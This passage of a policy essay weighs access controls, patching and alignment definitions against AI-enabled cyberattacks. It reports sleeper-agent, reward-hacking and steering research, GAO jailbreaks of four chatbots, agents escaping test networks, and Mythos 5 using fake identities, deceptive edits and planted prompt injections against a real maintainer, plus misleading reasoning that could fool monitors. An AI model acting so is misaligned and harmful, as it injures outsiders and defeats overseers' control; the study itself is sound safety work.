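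It is hard to judge what the framework has achieved. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agencies met the August 1 deadline but that the White House wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. An official said that talks on next steps were under way, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner listed basic matters that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. It makes sense to keep the test questions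 secret, because developers could train for them, but it's harder to see why the rules for taking part should be secret.

The administration has since added another voluntary agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

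### Developers, distributors and governments

If misuse depends mainly on deployment, investigators of a serious AI-enabled attack should usually find that somebody made a bad decision about releasing, reselling or overseeing a model. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, 2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examines in advance how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

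Distributors get little attention in arguments about refusals, but they help decide who can use models they had no part in training. They include cloud companies that sell access to other companies' models and websites that host downloadable ones. OpenAI says that it may have "less direct visibility" into customers who come through third-party platforms, and that it may limit their access to its more permissive models.

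The Belfer Center paper only partly supports the deployment view. It covers choices across a model's whole lifecycle, and a developer can make mistakes in training as well as in release. Its lessons also may not apply to intelligence services, because it focuses on terrorism.

### Defenders who are shut out

Rules that keep attackers away from a model also keep out some of the people those attackers target. According to mythos.one, Project Glasswing started with 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, too few to include most hospitals, town utilities and volunteer programmers.

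Defenders outside the partnership still benefited, because the partners included makers of widely used operating systems and browsers, whose repairs protect everyone who installs the update. This doesn't help an organisation that wrote its own software or can't update quickly. The June order tries to reach some of these defenders by telling the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. OpenAI's approach is to screen applicants with objective criteria and automated checks, which can handle far more of them than a committee could.

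Confidentiality is a harder problem for the deployment view, which depends on providers studying an account's history. Some customers use a model under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider keeps no record of their requests and so has no history to study. OpenAI warns that it may restrict its more permissive models for such uses. Yet a bank examining its own payment system has good reason not to want logs on another company's servers. Some careful defenders will therefore have to give up either their privacy or the more permissive model.

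A model that refuses all work on exploits also shuts out every defender, and gives them no way to apply for access. The objection is therefore stronger against a short list of partners than against vetting in general.

### Power over access

Vetting lets a few companies and officials decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. Two of Glasswing's partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so smaller competitors without the model are at a disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants for OpenAI's programme went through the same vetting as commercial customers, so a private company judged which public agencies qualified. OpenAI seems uneasy about this role and says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it still writes the criteria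 and can change them.

Giving the decision to the state raises a different worry. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told PBS that the June order was a step in the right direction, but called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". The analyst feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic. An unpublished framework makes this fear hard to answer, because outsiders can't check decisions against the rules.

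Trained refusals concentrate power as well, since whoever trains the model decides what it refuses for every user. An applicant who is denied access at least knows that someone made a decision, and can complain. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such complaints more effective.

### Stolen and disguised accounts

An identity check shows whose documents an applicant holds, but little about what the applicant intends. Some criminals have stolen legitimate customers' access keys. An intelligence service can give its officer a genuine passport, a registered company and a plausible career in security, and a check against a list of known scammers would not flag any of them.

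Letting in more defenders makes this worse. Suppose every vetted account has a one in 1,000 chance of coming under an attacker's control in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to at least one account is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. A provider that responds to the complaint about exclusion by admitting thousands of people has to assume that some of them are attackers, and plan for it.

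Monitoring is the usual defense against stolen accounts, because a thief is unlikely to use an account as its owner did. Limits on each account also restrict how much a thief can do with it. But a ban comes only after the account has been misused, and the threat of prosecution does little to deter an officer acting on their own government's orders. Better models also leave less time to detect an attack. Reviewing an account's history works when an attack takes hundreds of requests over several weeks, but much less well when an agent can complete it in one long session.

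Restricting access to a model also stops helping once attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere, most obviously by downloading it. Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits lasted about five months, judging by the September report on Zhipu's newest model. The software makers in Project Glasswing had that time to fix the flaws they found.

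## The case for protecting the targets of misuse

If restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about five extra months, the restriction's value depended on how they used them. Some people therefore think the defenders' work matters more than the restriction. In their view, neither refusals nor access rules will keep capable models from capable attackers for long, so most of the effort should go into protecting attackers' targets, such as software, networks and public debate.

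Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make an early, general version of this case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling which AI systems people develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also gets in the way of beneficial uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Training a frontier model requires scarce chips, but a finished model can be copied without them.

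Anderljung and Hazell add that restricting a capability is a blunt tool, because it acts long before any harm, when nobody knows what the user will do. Later measures can be based on what the user made and how they used it. They still think some restrictions are necessary, and point out that governments restrict many ingredients of chemical weapons.

### Rescorla's argument

The security engineer Eric Rescorla applies this reasoning to current models in a draft policy paper, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). Rescorla considers the safeguards on hosted models modestly effective, but an attacker who finds them too much trouble can switch to an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its safeguards with little loss of ability. A published model that resists such retraining today may also be vulnerable to a technique invented next year. At best, safeguards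 force a well-funded attacker to supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results than the most advanced models produce.

Attackers may not need the most advanced models. In June, Sandra Joyce, the head of Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee that attackers have already used less sophisticated models, connected to purpose-built software, to find vulnerabilities (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026).

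Rescorla concludes that policy should address the effects of misuse, with more secure software against cyberattacks, verifiable sources against disinformation, and controls on ingredients against chemical and biological weapons. This argument applies only to sophisticated users. For sexual images made without consent, Rescorla recommends that mainstream platforms enforce their own rules, because making such images harder to produce and share could greatly reduce their number. Refusals and account bans could be worthwhile against petty criminals for the same reason.

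### Teaching agents to hack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should build offensive agents before attackers do. It begins with the point that writing an exploit has usually taken skilled people a long time, so attackers either picked a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools on many.

An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the money gained exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose a break-in would yield $2,000 and succeeds one time in 100. Each attempt is then worth $20 on average, which is too little for a skilled hacker's time. But an attacker using an AI agent that costs $5 per attempt would profit even though 99% of attempts fail. Agents therefore make it worth attacking obscure, badly maintained systems that hackers used to ignore, and some of those systems give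 access to more important ones.

This attacker is a criminal who wants money and will take it from anyone. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's files has always been willing to pay for skilled labour, so it gains less from cheap attempts, although it too can get in through a supplier with neglected security.

Zhuo and colleagues then explain why they expect each safeguard to fail. Filtering the training data doesn't remove a model's general ability to reason about code, and refusals and output filters miss harm spread across steps that each look harmless. Access controls work only while a capability is scarce. Somebody may leak a restricted model, copy it or independently build one as good, and then each company's rules govern only its own product.

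One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told the same House hearing that this transfers the abilities but not the safeguards. Distillation is also hard to detect. Rescorla notes that a distillation effort Anthropic attributed to Moonshot took over 3 million exchanges, while OpenAI was reportedly handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025.

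Zhuo and colleagues propose better tests that cover an attack from start to finish, followed by training in "cyber ranges", which are isolated replicas of real systems. An exploit there either works or fails, which gives a clear reward for reinforcement learning. The offensive agents would stay inside the range, and developers would use their findings to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws.

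The proposal itself therefore relies on access control, with release tiers for stronger agents and strict isolation for the ranges. This is consistent, since a developer can restrict its own agent without expecting to stop everyone else's. But isolation can fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped the network restrictions of a test in July 2026, then broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

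Offensive research can also burden defenders before it helps them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that models can write plausible but wrong security reports in seconds, while experts spend hours or days checking them.

### Fewer flaws to attack

Protecting a target from cyberattacks mostly means leaving fewer usable flaws in it. Defenders can use AI to search their own code, but finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the June hearing that the delay between a fix's release and its installation, the "patch gap", is long on far too many critical and government systems. Guariglia mostly recommends basic maintenance: keeping accurate inventories, updating promptly and retiring software that nobody maintains.

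*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to repair flaws, because most of the exploitation seen in company breaches doesn't necessarily involve newly discovered ones. Patching addresses only some breaches, though. The paper cites Verizon figures in which attackers exploited vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, but abused login credentials in 22% and used phishing in 16%.

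Jack Cable, who runs a company that secures AI-written code, told the hearing that "we will not be able to patch our way out". Cable wants developers to eliminate whole classes of flaws instead. The main candidates are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory. The older languages C and C++ don't protect against these errors, and Guariglia attributes at least 65% of software vulnerabilities to the lack of such protection.

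Rewriting a large program in a safer language such as Rust used to cost too much, but AI has made it far cheaper. Rescorla gives the example of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, whose developers moved it to Rust in under two weeks with Anthropic's Fable model. However, engineers can't carefully review so much new code, so it is still unclear how much security a large rewrite adds. Rescorla would start with hospitals, transport, power and water, along with widely used open-source software that no large company supports.

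### Accounts and sources

Propaganda targets what people believe, which can't be patched like software. Rescorla is skeptical of attempts to detect AI-generated material. The best detectors have very high error rates, and a propagandist can keep adjusting a fake until it evades them. Users can remove the invisible watermarks that some image generators add, and open-weight models don't have to add any.

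Rescorla would rather mark authentic content. Under the C2PA standard, a camera attaches a cryptographic signature to each photo and every editing program adds its own, so that a viewer can trace the image back to the device. Few devices do this yet, and iPhones don't. Social media sites and messaging apps often break the chain of signatures, and someone who extracts a camera's signing key can use it to sign fakes. Rescorla still considers verifiable sources the most practical defence, and suggests that governments begin by signing their own material.

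Digital signatures added by cameras work better against forged videos than against a flood of ordinary-looking posts. A short opinion about an election has no camera footage to sign, and it may contain nothing false. When one operator poses as hundreds of citizens, the deception is about who is posting. Tying posts to verified people would expose that, but Rescorla notes that most platforms make no real attempt to check identity. Verification would also take anonymity away from dissidents and whistleblowers.

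Platforms can look for and remove accounts that act together, whichever model wrote their posts. Protecting the target may have its clearest advantage here, because an operator whose model writes better posts still needs an audience.

### The race to repair

Hardening software takes time, and in the meantime attackers have tools similar to those of defenders. Rescorla admits that attackers will often find the same flaws and exploit them before patches arrive, and expects them to outpace defenders in the short term.

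*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this race mathematically. The attackers working on an unpatched flaw attract others, and the expected number of exploits stays finite only if their activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. A simplified version shows why both matter. Suppose attackers' activity against a flaw grows at rate *g*, while defenders find the flaw at rate *d* and then patch it at rate *r*, with random (exponentially distributed) waiting times. By the time the patch arrives, activity has on average multiplied by

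*d*/(*d* − *g*) × *r*/(*r* − *g*).

If *d* and *r* are 2% a day and *g* is 1%, activity quadruples. Doubling the speed of discovery reduces the factor to about 2.7. But if AI also raises *g* to 1.9%, the factor jumps to about 38, and at 2% there is no finite average, however fast defenders find flaws. (This doesn't mean endless attacks on every flaw. The few that stay open for a very long time dominate the average.)

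*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue and likewise finds that faster discovery isn't enough without the capacity to fix what it turns up.

Project Glasswing has produced such a queue. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for May 22, six weeks after the launch, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and 97 of them, or 6%, were known to be patched. Anthropic notes that the industry's convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported without a confirmed fix, so the share fixed had risen only to about 9%. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the early data "fishy" and objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026)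 that Anthropic wouldn't release the details, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws are serious.

Patches can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework designed for this purpose. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Schneier quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before the public patch, with only a rough idea of what it was about. Anyone slow to update is therefore in more danger once faster organisations have their fix.

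By November 2026, defenders were clearly under strain. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos found.

AI may eventually speed up repair as much as attack, but the test by Heldt and colleagues suggests it hasn't yet done so reliably. Of 209 publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. In five environments with unpublished solutions, repair scored higher in two and attack in three. The researchers chose these environments to match their own expertise and scored the two tasks differently, so the results don't give a general ratio of repair to attack.

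They also ran 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed the code and an AI attacker responded, and the attacker won 115. That result overstates the attacker's advantage because a repair that broke the program counted as an attacker win and the rounds weren't independent. The attacker could read each repair, but real attackers can do that too with open-source software.

### The need for a head start

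Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of defenders getting ahead of attackers. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities whose discovery was credited to Mythos, compared with 22 found earlier with Opus 4.6. But Rescorla concedes in a footnote that Mozilla had early access to Mythos. Its success therefore depended on an access restriction, which counts against the view that restrictions are futile.

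In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", which society should use to build up its defences. On this view, access controls can be worth having even though they will fail, as long as they last long enough for defenders to act. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, also argues that such preparation should reinforce controls on AI rather than replace them.

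Guariglia went further, telling the hearing that limits on which models companies may release are "neither appropriate nor necessary", because governments can harden their systems instead. But Guariglia also acknowledged that some critical systems may be impossible to patch. These would have to be replaced or shielded from attack, which could take far longer than five months. Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be especially exposed. Bengio and colleagues add that critical sectors, unlike attackers, struggle to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks.

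Some defenders expect the shortage of time to pass. Rescorla cites Mozilla's argument that software has a finite number of defects, so AI tools will eventually find them all. The evidence is mixed. A newer model found many more flaws in Firefox, but the maintainers of Curl, a widely used open-source library, reported that Mythos found only one new vulnerability. Developers also keep writing new code, and Cable says 13% of the changes coding agents made in his company's data contain vulnerabilities.

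Governments can give defenders more time, without restricting anyone's model, by disclosing the software flaws their agencies keep secret for spying. Guariglia cites EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA developed and kept for surveillance until hostile states and criminals obtained and used it. As AI makes others more likely to find a flaw that an agency is hiding, keeping it secret becomes less useful to the agency and more dangerous for everyone who runs the software.

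## Whether being easy to misuse is a failure of alignment

The dispute over weak alignment is partly about facts, such as how easily refusals break and how fast defenders can patch, and partly about what "alignment" means. If a spy jailbreaks a chatbot and has it write malware, the model is misaligned under one common definition because it helped with something it should have refused, but aligned under another because it did what its user wanted. Under the second definition, the problem lies with the user.

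### Aligned with whom

In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it pursues the objective that somebody intended. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the word this way. The definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) refers to what a system's "designers/users" want, but a company and its customers can want different things.

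Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define alignment by what the developer wants rather than what the user wants, because the companies behind the most advanced systems generally limit what those systems will do for users. They illustrate the difference with an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. If OpenAI had released this version, it would have been better aligned than the finished product in one sense, but easier to misuse.

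In the broad sense, an aligned model keeps to acceptable values no matter who is asking. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) counts a model as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts. *The Shadow Self* (2026) classifies failures triggered by malicious inputs, which would include jailbreaks, as "input-driven" misalignment.

The Pentagon's definition, which CNAS quotes from the lexicon of the department's AI office, is also broad. It describes alignment as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values" in what they do. It doesn't specify whose preferences count, so a model that acts on the preferences of a hostile intelligence officer could meet it.

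These definitions give different verdicts on the same events:

| What happens | Does the model follow its user? | Does it follow its developer? | Does it hold to acceptable values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy jailbreaks a hosted model into writing malware | Yes | No | No |
| A spy asks for an ordinary business email and uses it for phishing | Yes | Yes, as far as the model can tell | Yes, as far as the model can tell |
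| A spy retrains a downloaded model to write malware | Yes | No, unless the spy now counts as the developer | No |
| A government trains its own model to write covert propaganda | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent attacks a stranger's software during a harmless task | No | No | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a phishing email to argue against relying on refusals. Guest and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's definition, under which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. By that standard, a model that is fooled into writing the email is still aligned with its developer. Being easy to misuse is therefore a failure of alignment when the developer meant the model to refuse and the request gave it reason to, as with most jailbreaks, but not when the request looks innocent.

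### How the definition changes who is responsible

If alignment means following the user, a jailbroken model is working as it should. Responsibility then falls on the user and on whoever gave them access, and the natural responses are vetting, monitoring and prosecution. If alignment means following the developer, a jailbreak is more like a product defect, which the developer should repair.

In the broad sense of alignment, developers are responsible for their intentions as well as their mistakes, so it is the only sense in which a government's propaganda model is misaligned. But it requires somebody to decide which values are acceptable. CNAS points out that developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while national security work can require keeping secrets from people without clearance, deceiving an enemy and using force. It attributes the confrontation between the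 Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 partly to different views of how to handle reliability and alignment in military use.

Guest and colleagues describe a "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with. Aligning a model more closely with its developer reduces the danger if a customer wants to misuse it, but increases the danger if the developer, whether a company or a government, wants to misuse it. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to serve them poses the same problem. Asking the original developer for better refusals does little in these cases. Guest and colleagues instead want governments to keep malicious actors away from very large computing clusters, and suggest limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models.

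Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a similar argument about future AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. A would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with a system that ignores orders, so successful alignment creates a risk of misuse. They think the same trade-off might exist in a milder form in current systems. That is plausible for training that makes a model better at following instructions, because a criminal benefits from it as much as anyone. The trade-off doesn't apply to refusal training, which makes a model less obedient to criminals.

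Better alignment can also increase risk by making a model safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 100, all of them to the developer, while a catastrophe would cause losses of 500 to the developer and 10,000 to society as a whole. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. A safety improvement that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% would lead the developer to release the model, leaving society worse off on average than if it had not been released. Refusals that hold up in a demonstration but not against a determined attacker could have this effect. Guest and colleagues propose letting someone other than the developer block a release, for example through licensing.

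### Tampering and misalignment

CNAS separates misalignment from "adversarial compromise", where an enemy has interfered with a system. Misalignment can arise from training with no enemy involved, and it may get worse as a system becomes more capable. A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find more of them if its developer makes it more capable.

Being easy to misuse overlaps with being misaligned because a compromised model may behave like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools detect and reduce both problems. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. An agency that found such behaviour in a model it had bought might not be able to tell whether an enemy had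 planted it.

CNAS is mainly concerned with systems that the US government itself relies on. An enemy who jailbreaks a public chatbot to attack American networks hasn't compromised any government system, so the paper's distinction doesn't settle how to classify misuse. Two of CNAS's recommendations are still relevant: that CAISI make alignment one of its focus areas, and that agencies run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators.

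### The alignment paradox

*The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024), an essay that also appeared in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that the better a developer aligns a model, the easier it may be for an adversary to misalign it.

The reasoning is that a model can't avoid bad behaviour without representing what bad behaviour is. Alignment training sharpens the model's distinction between good and bad behaviour and separates it from the rest of what the model has learned. Someone who finds that distinction may then be able to reverse it while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

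*The AI Alignment Paradox* gives three examples, the first of which involves changing the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that it computes from a prompt before answering. Let *v*(*x*) be the state that leads to a neutral answer to prompt *x*, and *v*⁺(*x*) the state that leads to a pro-Putin answer. The two differ by roughly the same amount whatever the prompt:

*v*⁺(*x*) ≈ *v*(*x*) + *c*.

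Adding *c* to the state therefore slants the answer. This works more reliably when the difference varies less from prompt to prompt. Suppose the state has only two numbers. If the difference is (3, 0) for every prompt, adding (3, 0) works every time. If it is (3, 0) for half the prompts and (0, 3) for the rest, the average is (1.5, 1.5), and adding that may not slant either kind of answer. According to the essay, the difference is likely to be more constant in a better-aligned model.

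This attack normally requires open weights, and anyone who has those can already retrain the model cheaply, so the paradox adds little to the danger of open-weight models.

The essay's argument about jailbreaks rests on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), a theoretical paper that treats a model as a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved components. Text typical of the ill-behaved component makes the model more likely to continue that way. As a simplified example, suppose the odds of bad behaviour start at one in 1,000 and each sentence of a hostile prompt doubles them. After about ten sentences, the odds are even. Training that lowers the starting odds to one in a million only raises the number of sentences needed to about 20. But if the training also makes the model distinguish more sharply between good and bad behaviour, each sentence may have a stronger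 effect. If each sentence multiplied the odds by eight, seven sentences would be enough even from the lower starting odds.

Under the same theory, the paradox has limits. An attacker needs a longer hostile prompt if the model begins with an instruction to behave well, and a refusal early in a conversation makes later refusals more likely. The theory shows only that a long enough prompt exists. The attacker still has to find it and get it past the provider's filters.

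In the essay's last example, the attacker uses a separate program to rewrite the model's answers, without tampering with the model itself. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a neutral sentence about the invasion of Ukraine so that it justified the attack, but it would remove the justification from a slanted sentence. An attacker could use the resulting pairs of slanted and neutral text to train another model to add the slant. The essay gives the hypothetical case of an autocratic state offering its citizens a foreign chatbot through a website that edits every answer this way. Since the original model performs only acceptable tasks, this example supports the deployment view more than it supports concern about weak alignment.

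The essay is an opinion piece with no measurements comparing strongly and weakly aligned models, and other evidence is mixed. In a multiple-choice test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. The model can clearly tell aligned answers from misaligned ones and switch between them on instruction, as the paradox requires. But answering a question about how a misaligned AI would behave isn't the same as behaving like one. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the paradox better, because it refused every direct harmful request but simple attacks almost always succeeded against it.

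CAISI's 2025 comparison suggests that safety training makes models harder to misuse. The American models probably had more of it than DeepSeek's and were much harder to jailbreak, though filters outside the models may explain part of the gap. Even if better alignment did make a model easier to turn toward harm, that would be no reason to prefer weak alignment, because a model without refusals will help an attacker who hasn't altered its behavior.

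### Models that learn to cheat

Research on reward hacking suggests that misalignment can itself make a model easier to misuse. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to earn the reward during reinforcement learning without doing the work. CNAS describes a robotic arm that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that its human judges thought it had grasped the object. Similarly, a coding model can learn to pass automatic checks with code that doesn't work.

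In November 2025, Anthropic published research on how learning to cheat on coding tests affects a model's other behaviour. CNAS reports that models that learn to cheat can become more inclined towards sabotage, deception and "cooperation with malicious activities". Cheating on a coding test has no obvious connection with helping a criminal, so learning to cheat must have changed the models' behaviour more generally.

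Standard safety training didn't fully undo the change, because the models appeared aligned on prompts similar to those in the training but remained misaligned on other tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable did help. They still cheated, but according to CNAS they didn't learn to associate cheating with misbehavior, so they didn't become more likely to misbehave in general. Developers could then discourage the cheating itself with instructions when they deployed the model.

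Other research has found the same kind of spread, known as emergent misalignment, in models trained on narrow examples of harmful behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that such training substantially raised misalignment rates on the paper's own tests too.

If these results apply to commercial models, a developer could accidentally weaken a model's resistance to misuse while training it to write better code. Testing the model with ordinary harmful requests might not reveal the damage, because safety training covers those prompts. These results are the best evidence that weak alignment in the narrow sense is connected to ease of misuse. They show that training can cause the problem, but not how many released models have it. CNAS noted in March 2026 that misaligned behaviour had so far been more severe in experiments than in actual use.

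### Harm without a malicious user

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people during a test, although nobody had asked them to. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated network. To see the models' full abilities, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

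In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. It also planted instructions meant to hijack other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

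A year earlier, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) had called it "increasingly unlikely" that an agent with a harmless objective would carry out a plan that overtly harmed others, on the grounds that alignment training makes models better at inferring what a user leaves unsaid. Mythos 5 did this badly, failing both its user and its developer. This was not misuse in Anderljung and Hazell's sense, because no person intended any harm.

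UK AISI was partly responsible for the incident. It accepts that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task was impossible within the rules, although agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed. The institute also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because models with alignment training hadn't clearly needed such instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as reliably acting as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given", but some of the limits in this case were unstated.

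Unclear limits don't fully explain the model's behaviour, however. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it generally said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

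Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often justified the attack on the grounds that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found that all its clearly invalid arguments supported this conclusion. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, which would make the problem related to reward hacking, but they didn't know enough about the training to check.

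They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or less. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it usually stated that its tools were returning made-up results. When Mythos 5 didn't try, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm, which suggests that a more capable version with the same training would attack more often. Anthropic's later models tried far less often, with Mythos 5.1 doing so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which may explain part of the improvement.

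The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is a problem for anyone who judges models by their answers to harmful requests. A model can correctly identify a harm when asked about it directly and still cause that harm during a long task. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed a separate incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

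The incident also exposes a gap in access controls, because checking who the user is can't prevent harm that the user never intended. The developers trusted UK AISI, a government tester, enough to let it disable their filters, so no identity check would have flagged it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI models broke into a real website during a test by another trusted organization, the security firm Irregular, because the site had the same name as a fictional company in the test. UK AISI's response is to restrict what its agents can reach on the internet and to monitor them in real time, so that containment no longer depends on the model staying within its limits.

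## How well safeguards on hosted models hold

The agents in UK AISI's incident ran with their developers' cyber misuse filters switched off. Most people use hosted models with all safeguards on, so the danger from weak refusals depends partly on how hard it is to bypass them all at once. GAO, FAR.AI and UK AISI have each measured that difficulty, and their results seem to conflict. GAO got attack plans from the products of all four companies it tested, but a few months later FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for models from two of those companies.

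### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, then the four most used AI platforms. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios, one involving a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other an attack on the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

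The safeguards on every platform reacted, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got past them every time with common techniques. Each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts included a fire department's bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO judged all four plans feasible.

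GAO bypassed the safeguards on all four platforms it tested, but it tested each only once, which isn't enough to establish that safeguards always fail. If the true chance of a bypass were 47%, four bypasses in four tests would happen one time in 20. ABC News notes that GAO didn't disclose which result came from which platform, so the tests can't be used to compare the companies.

The tests didn't measure uplift directly either. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, and says the platforms helped by turning it into a viable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That would save a lot of time, but measuring the difference properly would take a second team with the same assignment and no AI. Neither scenario involved hacking or propaganda.

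The four companies told GAO that they continually test and expand their safeguards, use several layers of them, and have made improvements since the spring. These comments are too general to show whether GAO's techniques would still work, and the only way to find out is to repeat the tests. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, told reporters about the companies' assurances but still concluded that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous".

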